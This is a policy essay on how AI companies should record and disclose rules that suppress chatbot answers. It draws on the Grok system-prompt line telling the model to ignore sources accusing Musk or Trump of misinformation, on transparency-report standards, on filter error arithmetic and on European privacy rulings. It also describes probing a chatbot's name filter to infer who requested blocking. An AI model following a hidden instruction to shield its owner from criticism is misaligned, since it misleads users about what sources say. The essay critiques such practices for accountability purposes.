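In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change in posts on X. The entry below comes from his statements, as reported in Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) and The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

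| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and version | None given |
| Origin | The company. An employee added the line without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved |
| Ground | No law or policy given. The employee thought that the change would help |
| Target | Elon Musk and Donald Trump, on the topic of misinformation |
| Breadth | Every source that makes the accusation, however reliable |
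| Location | System prompt, in the instructions for using search |
| What the user sees | An answer that leaves out those sources. Users could inspect the prompt |
| Products and countries | Grok 3. Countries not stated |
| Dates | Start not stated. Users had reported the line, and xAI had removed it, by February 23, 2025 |
| Decision | One employee, who had previously worked at OpenAI. The company's review missed the change |
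| Limits | The statements do not establish how many answers the line affected |
| Outcome and review | Reversed. Babuschkin said that the change was "obviously not in line with our values" |
| Challenge | No formal route mentioned. Users complained on X |

Nearly all of this relies on statements by one executive whose company was facing criticism. The missing start date matters most, because without it nobody can work out how many conversations the line affected. The ground field is also empty. If xAI had required a complete entry, approved by a second person, before any rule took effect, the employee would have had to cite a policy in that field, and there was apparently none to cite.

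Babuschkin argued that "the system is working as it should", because users could read the prompt and xAI reversed the change once they objected. He has a point, since users caught the line soon after Grok 3's release, whereas the names blocked by ChatGPT went unnoticed for much longer. But The Decoder pointed out that the prompt also contained an instruction never to display the prompt itself. Babuschkin said this was only meant to stop it from appearing in answers by accident.

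### Published system prompts

A published system prompt is a partial record of suppression rules. In a post quoted by Windows Central, Babuschkin said xAI leaves its prompts open because "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok". After a second unauthorised change a few months later, xAI said it would publish the prompt on GitHub. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in 2024.

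Unlike an entry the company writes, a published prompt is the exact text the model receives. If the company publishes every version, readers can compare them and date each change. But readers can seldom tell from the text why a line is there or who asked for it. The Grok line, for example, could have come from Musk, a lawyer or a junior employee.

Even a complete prompt leaves out rules applied outside it. A published prompt would not have shown the fine-tuning or steering vectors behind Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5. After making the safeguard visible, Anthropic revised the system card and added a list of changes, including that flagged requests now go to an Opus model. The list is useful, but it also shows that Anthropic removed a footnote about models with the earlier safeguard, so anyone who wants to read the footnote has to find an old copy of the card. A suppression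 record should keep the old text beside the new.

The Decoder found another change in April 2025. Grok had previously named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, but now it answered that the question was hard to settle. The Decoder saw the same change in two versions of Grok and with several wordings of the question, and took this as a sign that xAI had made it deliberately. That is plausible, but retraining for some other purpose could have had the same effect, and without a record of rules nobody outside xAI can tell which happened.

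Some published instructions are hard to classify. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The instruction names no person or topic, but a model that follows it may discount reporting on almost anything. A company should record an instruction like this as a suppression rule if it makes the model ignore or discount a class of sources. It should also test the instruction's effect, because readers cannot predict it from the wording.

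### Who needs which fields

The user needs to know what is missing from an answer and how to object. A person named in a rule needs to know that the rule exists. The complainant needs to know whether the company acted and how broadly. A publisher or author whose work the system no longer quotes needs to see the complaint and the complainant's name in order to respond.

Researchers need many entries that software can search, along with the sampled suppression events, to measure errors. Regulators need any records that would show the company broke the law, including those it would rather hide. The public mostly needs to see who demands suppression and how often companies agree.

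In the table, "Own" means full access to entries or conversations that concern the person. A "Summary" names governments and companies but describes private individuals only by type.

| Fields | User | Person named | Complainant | Publisher or author | Researchers | Regulators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, dates, products, countries | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
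| Origin and copy of the demand | Summary | Own | Own | Own | Full | Full | Summary |
| Ground, limits, outcome, challenge | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Target and breadth | Summary | Own | Own | Own | Full | Full | Summary |
| Evidence behind the decision | Summary | Own | Own | Own | Full | Full | Summary |
| Location and exact settings | Summary | Summary | Summary | Summary | Full | Full | Summary |
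| Sampled prompts and blocked answers | Own | None | None | None | Full | Full | None |

These are starting points, and some cases will call for more disclosure or less. The company should withhold a complainant's name from the person named if revealing it could endanger the complainant. Researchers should need separate permission to see the settings of rules about weapons. The company would still have to remove names and other private details from any field marked "Full" for the public.

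Lumen uses tiered access. A member of the public can open one full notice per email address every 24 hours, while researchers who plan to publish their findings can apply for wider access. Lumen may also let only its affiliated researchers see the full web addresses of sites likely to host defamatory or intimate material. The daily limit is tight, since one visitor would have needed at least two days to read both complaints against Press Gazette. A better arrangement for AI rules would leave the public copy open and limit only the sensitive fields.

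### Public entries or confidential ones

Advocates of free expression want the public to see demands for suppression, especially those from governments. The Santa Clara Principles, content moderation standards written by civil society groups, hold that states should not bar companies from publishing official demands unless the ban has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. The Lumen investigations support this view, since each depended on details that a summary would have left out.

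Complainants have good reasons not to want a public record. Someone who asks a chatbot company to stop repeating a false accusation does not want a permanent public page that repeats it, and someone hiding from a violent former partner may not want any page. If a complaint leads to publicity, people with the strongest cases may not complain. Google partly accepts this argument and does not send complainants' contact details to Lumen.

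Companies worry about liability and cost. A public entry would show when a company learned of a false accusation, which could count against it under Volokh's theory of defamation. This risk mostly affects companies that ignore complaints, because the same entry is evidence of good faith for a company that acted promptly. The cost depends on the number of rules, since a company that receives thousands of similar privacy requests could publish one rule and add a short line for each request.

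People inside the company can also falsify records, and more detailed forms would give them more to falsify. Brandes cites a survey in which most of the practitioners who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records. In one account, colleagues altered records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

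Meta has published a workable compromise for government and court demands. Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* sets out five principles:

1. Publish copies of the demands by default, each with a summary of what Meta did in response.
2. Withhold or redact anything that could put a person in danger.
3. Remove details that identify users or the people who reported them.
4. Publish the demands of greatest public interest first, such as those about politicians or major news.
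5. Obey legal bans on publication, but disclose as much as possible about the order and its existence.

An AI company could adopt these principles almost unchanged, because they make publication the default and limit the reasons for departing from it. The third principle would matter most for demands from private individuals. Under the fifth, the company could still publicly record a secret order by publishing a numbered entry with most of the fields blank.

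Meta's wording leaves it room to withhold orders and summaries. In the version that Lumen reproduces, Meta says it will try to publish copies of "all" government and court orders and promises that a summary "will" accompany each one. Meta's own page omits "all" and says that a summary "should" accompany each one.

The larger weakness is that when a government complains about a post, Meta first checks the post against its own rules. If the post breaks them, Meta removes it worldwide and leaves the case out of its report on legal restrictions. Meta considers sending a copy of the demand to Lumen only at a later stage, if it acts on the demand because of local law. A government could therefore get a post removed without appearing in the report if the post also broke one of Meta's rules.

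This gap would be even larger for AI companies because their policies are broad. Almost any official request to suppress a political topic could fall under a rule about misinformation or harm. The entry should therefore name everyone who asked for the suppression, even if the company would have blocked the material anyway.

### Who should hold the record

Having the company publish its own record is the cheapest and fastest option. GitHub, for example, posts the takedown requests it receives to a public archive in real time. But a company that controls its own record can edit it, delay it or let it lapse, as Google did when the total in its public copyright report stopped changing for months.

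A university has less reason to hide anything, and Lumen has shown that a university can run a large archive for more than two decades. But such an archive depends on voluntary contributions. Lumen lists 25 current and past contributors, and 15 of them have stopped or paused. A public body can require companies to contribute and to use the same form. But governments are among those demanding suppression, so a government agency would be holding evidence against other parts of government. The DSA figures also show that compulsion alone doesn't make the entries accurate.

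Zornetta (2026, Rutgers Law Record) discusses proposals for a separate body to verify what platforms report, and cites Ben Wagner and colleagues on why that body should be independent and not part of a regulator. The same reasoning applies to whoever holds the suppression record.

The best arrangement divides the job between the company and an independent archive. The company writes each entry, keeps the full version, and sends a copy to the archive on the day the rule takes effect. The archive publishes the public fields and gives researchers access to the rest. Regulators can inspect both copies but cannot alter either. The archive's dated copy would expose any later editing by the company, but not a rule that the company never reported. The Santa Clara Principles also call on governments to publish the demands they make. Where governments do this, the archive could find some unreported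 rules by comparing those demands with the company's entries.

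## Reporting totals that can be interpreted

A company should publish counts of suppression events as well as an entry for each suppression rule, but these counts are easy to misread. Suppose a company reports that its filter against weapons instructions blocked 1,095 answers last month. Nearly all of those blocks could have been mistakes, but readers may assume that the filter prevented 1,095 dangerous answers.

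### A filter that blocks 1,095 answers

Suppose users sent the chatbot 1,000,000 requests that month, 100 of them harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 1,000 | about 1,095 |
| Allowed | 5 | about 998,900 | about 998,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

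About 91% of the blocks are mistakes. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more wrong blocks than right ones.

This filter scores very differently on three standard measures. Its precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is about 9%. Its recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, is 95%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 99.9%. Accuracy is almost useless here because a filter that never blocked anything would score higher, at 99.99%.

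Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same filter would make about 10,490 blocks, and only 9% would be mistakes. In a laboratory test where half the prompts are harmful, its precision would be 99.9%. A company could truthfully publish that result and still mislead readers about how many of its blocks are mistakes, so the error rate has to be measured on real requests.

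A filter may still be worth having even if 91% of its blocks are mistaken. Refusing one harmless question in a thousand could be justified if it stops 95 attempts to build a weapon, but not if it spares the company some embarrassment. To judge this, readers need the number of requests, the reason for the rule and the error rate as well as the total.

### Retries and partial answers

The total also depends on what the company counts as one block. Suppose everyone whose harmless question is blocked rewords it once, everyone with a harmful request tries nine more times, and the filter blocks every attempt. A company that counts attempts would report 2,950 blocks, of which 68% are mistakes. Counting this way makes the filter look busier and more precise, even though the filter itself hasn't changed.

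Partial answers can raise or lower the reported total. If the filter fully blocks 1,095 answers and removes a passage from 2,000 others, the company could report 3,095 suppressed answers. If it instead starts giving partial answers in 700 of those 1,095 cases, a count of full blocks falls to 395, and the company appears to be suppressing much less.

| What the company counts | Published total |
|---|---|
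| Requests blocked in full, without retries | 1,095 |
| Every blocked attempt | 2,950 |
| Requests blocked in full, plus 2,000 partial answers | 3,095 |
| Requests blocked in full, after 700 blocks become partial answers | 395 |

The best unit to count is the request, counted once no matter how often the user repeats it. Retries, partial answers and rerouted answers should each have a separate row. The company also has to publish how it identifies a retry, such as the same user triggering the same rule again within an hour. For suppression through training, the company should report how often the model refuses prompts from a fixed test set, and keep that result out of the total.

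### Finding the mistakes

Reviewers can estimate precision from the random sample of suppression events that the company keeps. In the example, an estimate from a sample of 200 would usually fall within about four percentage points of the true share of mistakes. Recall is much harder to estimate. Only five of the almost one million allowed requests were harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 allowed answers would probably include none of them. The company would have to run prepared harmful prompts through the filter and state that the recall figure comes from a test.

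Appeals are a poor substitute for sampling because most people don't appeal, and some never notice the suppression. If 20 of the 1,000 wrongly blocked users appeal and all of them win, the company can report that it reversed fewer than 2% of its blocks. Appeals are still worth reporting because they show whether the company corrects the mistakes that people bring to it.

### Two existing standards

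Under the Santa Clara Principles, a company should publish the number of posts and accounts it acts against, by country and by the rule broken, along with appeals and their results. It should also publish the number of posts it restores without an appeal after noticing its own mistake. An AI company needs to report the same count for mistakes like the block on David Mayer's name.

The principles are most detailed on government demands. A company should name the state body behind each demand and report whether a court issued it, whether the company complied, and whether the demand was based on local law or the company's own rules. It should also report the accuracy of its automated systems by language and type of content. Ideally, it should publish all this every quarter in a machine-readable format. But the list omits the total number of posts, so readers could not calculate the share removed.

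Twelve major companies endorsed the original 2018 version. According to the Santa Clara Principles' *Toolkit for Social Media Companies*, very few followed through.

The EU has made a similar scheme compulsory for services that the DSA covers. The template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has separate counts for orders and items, so a company that receives one order listing ten items and another listing one must report two orders and eleven items. Removals, demotions, age limits and labels go in separate columns. For complaints, the company reports how many decisions it upheld, partly reversed or fully reversed. It must give accuracy, precision and recall for each type of automated system, and explain any change that affects how it calculates its numbers. It must also estimate how much illegal or forbidden content users saw, for example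 as a share of all views.

The European Commission welcomed the first reports on this template in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) and said that people could now easily compare platforms. Trujillo and colleagues' comparison of eight platforms is less encouraging. For its moderation of users' content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15%. If both figures are right, its software missed nearly every violation but was still correct about nearly everything, like the filter that never blocks. But YouTube may have calculated recall in an unusual way, since its recall for advertisements was 99.96%. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% with a recall of 52%.

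Companies also filled in the same form differently. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke these measures down by country instead of by language, and Pinterest did not provide the breakdown. Mozilla's *2025 Transparency Reports* (2026) explains that some figures in its DSA report cover only the EU, while its copyright figures cover the whole world because it does not track them by country. Adding the two together would not give a meaningful total.

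For AI, a useful report on one rule could combine the two standards with a few additions. The table uses the filter from the example.

| Figure | What the company would report | Nearest existing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Requests, each counted once, with retries listed separately | The DSA template's distinction between orders and items |
| Denominator | 1,000,000 requests checked | None that fits. The DSA's share of views measures what got through |
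| Kind of suppression | 1,095 full blocks, with partial and rerouted answers in other rows | The DSA's separate columns for each restriction |
| Origin and ground | The company's own rule against weapons instructions | The Santa Clara rows for government demands |
| Mistaken blocks | About 91%, from a random sample of 200 | Precision in the DSA template |
| Missed requests | About 5%, from prepared test prompts | Recall in the DSA template |
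| Appeals and reversals | 20 appeals and 20 reversals, plus any mistakes corrected without an appeal | Both standards |
| Changes in counting | The old and new totals for the same month | The DSA's required explanation, which need not include both totals |

The company should report each rule separately, because a handful of blocks that a government demanded would disappear in a total of several thousand.

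### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish regular figures, but most of these are not about what their AI systems suppress. The numbers below come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), and Anthropic's separate report on government requests. They cover January to June 2026 unless the table gives another period.

| What the figure counts | OpenAI | Anthropic |
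|---|---|---|
| Government requests for the content of conversations | 146 | 2 (July to December 2025) |
| Government requests for other user data | 620 | 20 (July to December 2025) |
| Emergency requests for user data | 28 | 0 (July to December 2025) |
| Reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material | 126,597 | 15,079 |
| Banned accounts | No total on this page | 11.4 million |
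| Suppressed answers | No total on this page | No total on this page |

None of these figures measures output suppression. A request for user data lets a government read what somebody wrote, but doesn't change what the chatbot tells anyone. A ban stops one customer from using the service, whereas a suppression rule can affect every customer. A company could ban millions of accounts and rarely withhold an answer, or do the reverse.

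Definitions also need to stay stable between reports. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 bans in the first half of 2025 and described them as enforcement of its Usage Policy. Anthropic (2026) counted 1.45 million in the second half, and its description added the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic had begun counting more kinds of bans or had only described them more fully. The total then rose almost eightfold, to 11.4 million, while the wording stayed the same. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection, more users or a campaign against automated sign-ups, but readers cannot tell which from the page.

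Anthropic reported that it received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans in that period. Neither percentage is an error rate, because many owners of fake accounts never appeal, some innocent users give up, and some of the appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

Both companies also publish DSA reports. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, the customised chatbots called GPTs, a developer forum and the first version of Sora. OpenAI says it received no orders from EU authorities under the relevant article in 2025. It enters a zero where nothing happened and leaves a field blank where the question does not apply. An AI scheme should copy this distinction.

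Other choices make OpenAI's data harder to interpret. If it removes an item and also closes the user's account, it reports two actions. It reports warnings to users under suspensions of service, so the total for suspensions includes people who never lost access. Its median response time for a broad category is the unweighted median of the subcategories' medians, so a subcategory with two notices counts as much as one with 2,000. OpenAI discloses all of this and warns that the figures may not be comparable between services or periods.

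The greater problem is that these reports can leave out refused or shortened answers. In its report for 2024, OpenAI listed the actions it may take, such as closing accounts, disabling links to shared conversations, blocking reported search results and removing GPTs from its store. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) gives a similar list. Blocking a search result closely resembles delisting, but neither list includes refusing or shortening an answer. The DSA template counts restrictions on information that users provide, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model, so a company could fill in the form conscientiously without reporting any refusals.

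Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) acknowledges that the template is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". Its data include web addresses that the company's search provider blocked at Anthropic's direction, but exclude the parts of Claude.ai outside the law's scope, where, according to the accompanying text, Anthropic's trained safeguards also operate. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which brings stricter reporting duties from January 2027. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say it is still unclear whether the chat function will ever be designated in its own right.

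The companies' error figures are also incomplete. OpenAI's 2024 report cites a 42% improvement in its moderation model on an internal test that combines precision and recall. Readers can't calculate an error rate from that figure without the starting score. Anthropic's estimate that one hidden Fable safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic is closer to a useful suppression figure because it has a denominator. But it was a forecast for a single rule and included no count of mistakes.

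### Standard reports and the Transparency Index

In 2010 Google first reported how many government requests it had received to remove content or hand over information. There were more than 1,200 requests from 36 jurisdictions. Brazil made 398 requests covering more than 19,000 items, so its share of the total depends heavily on whether requests or items are counted. An equivalent report for AI should also separate products, because a demand about Gemini, Google's chatbot, may change answers to many different questions, while a demand about web search usually removes particular links.

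*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) recounts this history and proposes regular reports for companies that build large AI models. According to the paper, the best social media reports put the information in one place, gave it a clear structure and explained its context. But the platforms decided for themselves what to include, used different formats and often did not explain their calculations. The paper therefore recommends that outsiders choose the contents, that all companies use the same format, and that every statistic come with its method. It bases the contents on the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose.

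*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies out of 100. IBM got 95 and xAI got 14. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were in a middle group that averaged 36. Meta's score was about half what it had been the year before. The index did not score Microsoft.

One indicator covers statistics on how a company enforces its acceptable use policy, the rules for what customers may do with a model. As worded, it does not require figures on suppressed answers, so a company could presumably satisfy it with a count of banned accounts. The new edition also dropped earlier indicators on whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals, both essential under the Santa Clara Principles. A high score on the index is therefore weak evidence that a company discloses what its models withhold.

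The index itself lacks stable definitions. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. But they had rewritten the indicators, added companies and gathered the information themselves for six companies, whereas in 2024 every company submitted a report. Some of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing energy use that it had reported the year before. Readers can't tell from the two averages how much of the 18-point fall comes from the new method.

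### When totals pass for accountability

Critics of transparency reports argue that companies improve whatever they have to count and then present the numbers as proof of good conduct. Suppose the company in the example wants to look tough on weapons and makes its filter stricter, so that it catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It can now report 10,098 blocks, more than nine times as many as before, although it has stopped only four more harmful requests.

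Bommasani and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They note that some people see social media reports as marketing, that outsiders can rarely verify the figures, and that preparing the reports may take money from work that reduces harm. X is an example of how little a well-presented report can prove. Trujillo and colleagues gave X's transparency report 4.67 out of 5 for quality, tied with Facebook's and Instagram's for the highest score of the eight, but gave X's entries in the public database the lowest possible score.

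They reply that transparency is only a means to other goals, and that its value depends on how regulators and companies design it. An early DSA report from X supports this. The rules required X to list its moderators by language, and it had more than 2,000 whose primary language was English but no more than two each for Dutch, Polish, Italian and several others. X would have had little reason to volunteer that comparison. A total is more useful when someone other than the company chooses the breakdown, and harder to manipulate when the company must publish measures that trade off against each other. For example, the stricter filter would raise recall from 95% to 99% but lower precision from about 9% to 1%.

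Even these measures cannot show whether the rule is reasonable, because reviewers count a block as a mistake only if the rule did not require it. If a company replaced its rule against weapons instructions with one against any discussion of explosives, its filter would block many more questions about mining and history, but the published error rate would fall. Each total should therefore link to the version of the rule that applied during the period it covers.

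## Keeping personal data out of the disclosure

Publishing an entry for each suppression rule can identify people, which publishing only totals seldom does. If an AI company discloses that someone asked it to stop repeating an accusation of fraud, everyone who reads the record learns of the accusation. Leaving the entry out protects that person, but it hides a block that may be much too broad, or that the person obtained by lying. Google has faced the same conflict since 2014, and European regulators have fined it over two of the ways it disclosed removal requests.

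### The right to be forgotten

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia announced the forced sale of a property belonging to Mario Costeja González, a lawyer who owed money to the social security system. He later paid off the debt, but Google still linked to the announcement when people searched for his name. In 2009 he asked Google to remove the link, and it refused. The EU Court of Justice ruled in his favour in May 2014, in the case known as Google Spain.

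Under the ruling, people can require a search engine to drop a link from the results for their name if the page's information about them is "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive". This can apply even if the page was published lawfully. Google weighs each request against the public interest, and says on its request form that it may refuse to delist pages about financial scams, professional negligence, criminal convictions or the conduct of public officials. By May 2016 it had removed about 43% of the requested URLs, according to *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (Xue, Magno and colleagues, 2016).

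Delisting breaks the connection between a name and a page. A Lumen entry in the usual form, with the complainant's name and the URL, would publicly restore that connection, so privacy delistings are, unsurprisingly, largely missing from Lumen. Google's list of the kinds of request it shares includes copyright claims, defamation complaints, court orders and government demands, but has no category for European privacy delistings. Costeja González won his case, but because of the publicity his name now appears on thousands of websites.

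### Spain's €10 million fine

Google still sent some privacy requests to Lumen. On May 18, 2022, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, fined Google €10 million for giving Lumen the identities and email addresses of people who had asked it to remove material, along with their reasons and the URLs they complained about. AEPD (2022) found that Google had infringed the GDPR in two ways, by transferring the data without the legal basis that Article 6 requires and by hindering the right to erasure in Article 17. Each infringement accounted for half the fine.

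The second infringement arose partly from the design of Google's forms. Only one form, "Withdrawal under EU Privacy Law", mentioned data protection. Someone who wanted personal data erased might choose another option that seemed to fit, such as defamation, and Google would then handle the request under different rules. The AEPD concluded that sending Lumen the whole request left the purpose of erasure "in practice frustrated", because Lumen's database is open to the public.

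Google argued that it and Lumen had a legitimate interest in the transfer, a legal ground that can allow a company to use personal data without consent. It said that publishing the requests made removals more transparent and helped prevent fraud. Clifford Chance's *Spanish Data Protection Authority imposes 10 million euro fine on Google* lists the agency's three objections: Google had not told applicants about this interest or let them object, had no evidence that it had weighed the interest against theirs beforehand, and could have achieved the same aim without sending anyone's personal data.

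The third answer matters most for an AI record, because it conflicts with Lumen's view that a copyright notice is meaningless without the complainant's identity. The AEPD is right for some research. A researcher can find out whether one party sent thousands of requests without seeing any names, as long as the company replaces each name with a random code and always uses the same code for the same party. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, a study by Google employees of 3.2 million URLs, kept the requesters anonymous and still found that just 1,000 of them had made 16% of the requests. But a code can't show who gains from a removal, and nobody can check a court order against the court's files without the names in it, so approved researchers still need a way to see the originals.

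The AEPD also ordered Google to delete the data and to urge Lumen to do the same. CPO Magazine's *Spain Hands Google €10 Million GDPR Fine* reports that Lumen said it had honoured the request, and that Google was reconsidering what it shared.

Google could have appealed to Spain's National Court, the Audiencia Nacional. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, still lists the full €10 million, with no mention of an appeal. This suggests, but does not prove, that the fine stands.

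Google had also disputed the AEPD's authority, arguing that the case belonged to the Irish regulator. According to the law firm Linklaters, the AEPD replied that Google's American parent company controlled the data and offered services to people in Spain. An AI company therefore can't assume that European privacy law stops applying once it sends its records to an American university.

### Telling website owners

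Google also told website owners when it delisted their pages for privacy reasons. It gave them the URL but not the requester's name or the searches affected. It warned that the requester's name might appear only in a comment below the article, which made it harder to guess who had complained.

The AEPD still considered the messages personal data, because an owner could identify the requester without much effort. According to WILMap, a Stanford database of law on online intermediaries, the agency was concerned that owners might move the page to a new address or compile lists of delisted pages. In 2016 the agency fined Google €150,000.

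The Audiencia Nacional annulled that fine in April 2019, mainly on procedural grounds, in *SAN 1801/2019* (2019). The agency had used a penalty case to set a general policy, and its list of proven facts did not mention any of the three people who had complained. The judges also thought such messages could benefit requesters, since a site owner who learns of a delisting may remove the information at its source. Google told the court that it had sent 42,808 of these messages and knew of no owner who had used one maliciously, though it would not necessarily have heard about misuse.

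Swedish courts reached the opposite result. In March 2020 the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (2020) fined Google 75 million kronor, about €7 million, partly for mishandling two delistings but mainly for its messages to site owners. It ordered Google to stop sending them, arguing that an owner could republish the page at a new address, which would then appear in searches for the person's name. In its response, *Right to be Forgotten*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 called that order worrying.

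In November 2020 the Stockholm Administrative Court reduced the total to 52 million kronor but kept the 50 million for the messages. As Edvardsen reports in *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case*, Google had argued that the messages let site owners challenge mistaken or fraudulent removals. The court replied that a message sent after the removal comes too late for that. This reply is unconvincing, because a publisher can still get a mistake corrected afterwards, as Press Gazette did. The court argued more convincingly that when Google grants a request, it has already decided that the person's privacy outweighs the public's interest in finding the page by that name, and that the page itself stays online.

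An appeal court in Gothenburg set the fine at 50 million kronor in November 2021. The highest court refused to hear the case on December 20, 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Rejected Supreme Administrative Court appeal in IMY case against Google*.

The AEPD faulted Google for not properly informing people about the transfer to Lumen, while the Swedish authority objected that Google's form told people it would notify site owners, which might discourage them from requesting removal. A warning therefore does not make a disclosure acceptable if people must accept the disclosure to exercise their right to request removal. The Swedish rulings also limit what an AI company can tell publishers. If a chatbot stops quoting a publisher's work because of a complaint, the publisher should normally see that complaint, but if it came from a private individual in Europe on privacy grounds, the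 company should not pass it on without specific legal advice.

### A notice on every name search

Two of the people who complained to the AEPD had searched for their own names on Google. At the bottom of the page, each found a notice that Google had removed two results after a legal request, with a link to Chilling Effects or Lumen. Any employer or neighbour who searched for them could have seen it too.

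A uniform notice avoids this because it appears on every name search. Suppose Google has removed results for one name in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a name has a removal, given that the notice appears, is

P(removal | notice) = P(notice | removal) × P(removal) ÷ P(notice)

The notice always appears when there has been a removal, so P(notice | removal) is 1. How much the notice reveals about whether there was a removal then depends on how often it appears for names with no removals.

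| When the notice appears | P(notice) | Chance of a removal, given the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Only after a removal | 0.1% | 100% |
| After a removal, and on one in ten other names | about 10.1% | about 1% |
| On every name search | 100% | 0.1% |

With the uniform notice, the chance of a removal is the same after the search as before it. The middle row shows why a partial version is risky. Showing the notice on some unaffected names hides the removal fairly well, but a searcher who sees the notice still has reason to think a removal is ten times as likely as before. Under full protection, however, searchers learn from the notice only that such removals exist.

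A chatbot could add a similar line to every answer about a private individual, but the line would protect nobody if the rest of the answer revealed the block. ChatGPT's error message appeared only for blocked names, so adding a general privacy notice would not have hidden the block. The chatbot has to respond to a blocked name the same way it responds to a name it knows nothing about. In both cases, it could say that it can't provide information about this person, either because it has none or because a privacy rule applies. It should not claim to have no information, because that may be false.

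Random variation in a chatbot's answers makes this harder than in search. Suppose that, without a block, a chatbot would answer a question about a certain person one time in ten. A single refusal reveals almost nothing. But a user can ask 50 times, and the chance of 50 refusals in a row without a block is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If one name in 1,000 is blocked, 50 refusals raise the chance that this name is blocked from 0.1% to about 16%.

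A better approach is to make the suppression uniform. If a chatbot refuses to give any private individual's home address, nobody can tell from a refusal who complained, and the company doesn't need a list of names and can publish the rule in full. The rule will block some harmless answers, such as the address of a plumber who works from home, and it won't work for a false accusation against one person.

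### Identifying people from what remains

Xue and colleagues showed how much an outsider can learn even without the requesters' names. They began with 283 articles that Google had delisted. Google had notified the BBC, The Telegraph, the Daily Mail and The Guardian about these articles, and the outlets had republished the URLs for transparency. Many of the articles concerned sexual offences, murder or financial misconduct.

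Their method relied on Google delisting a page only for searches that include the requester's name. The articles mentioned about two names each on average. For each name, the researchers searched Google's UK site for the name together with the article's title, and if the article was missing from the results, they concluded that this person had requested the delisting. They identified 80 people this way, who accounted for 103 of the 283 delisted articles. The method failed for the rest, probably because those articles did not name the requester.

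The researchers then looked for delistings that nobody had published. They collected 85,123 URLs from the Spanish newspaper El Mundo, narrowed them to 4,164 articles that mentioned words such as "fraud", and tested 6,410 combinations of a name and a title. They found two such delistings and the people who had apparently requested them. The yield was small, but the process was mostly automated. Google limits how quickly anyone can send searches, so a larger attack would need many internet connections. Extrapolating from the British articles, the researchers estimated that such an attack could uncover 30% to 40% of delisted news pages in the EU, but they did not test this.

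Google could prevent the comparison by hiding an article from every search, but that would suppress far more than the law requires. And someone who knew the article existed could still notice its absence.

Being identifiable did not usually lead to more attention. The researchers compared interest in the requesters for two months before and after the newspapers republished the links. Google had search volume data for 22 of the 80 people. Interest rose for 10 of them and fell for 12. On Twitter, mentions rose for 20 people and fell for 24. A few people had sharp increases, which may have been due to chance. But the newspapers had published only URLs, and a list of names could have had a much larger effect.

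A chatbot with a name filter is easier to attack than a search engine because the attacker needs no articles or titles and can enter names to see which ones are blocked. Removing names from the public record won't help if outsiders can identify them by testing the product, so a company should check whether outsiders can detect its privacy rules before it publishes anything about those rules.

### Redaction, placeholders, delay and noise

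Lumen uses software to remove email addresses, telephone numbers and identity numbers from notices. It generally keeps the name of the person or company whose rights are at stake, so for defamation most of the protection comes from Google. Google withholds the sender's name and deletes it from the URLs. For defamation notices from the EU, Google usually withholds the sender's explanation too, unless a government sent the notice or the case is of high public interest, and it does not share court orders attached to EU notices.

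These rules have gaps. If a lawyer complains for a client, the client's name stays in the notice until someone tells Lumen. Google also lists the requester's name among the details it shares for court orders, so someone who wins a defamation order outside the EU may lose the anonymity that an ordinary complainant keeps. Redaction also fails when the remaining facts fit only one person. If an AI company removed a name from a rule but left "a mayor wrongly accused in a banknote bribery scandal", readers could easily identify the mayor.

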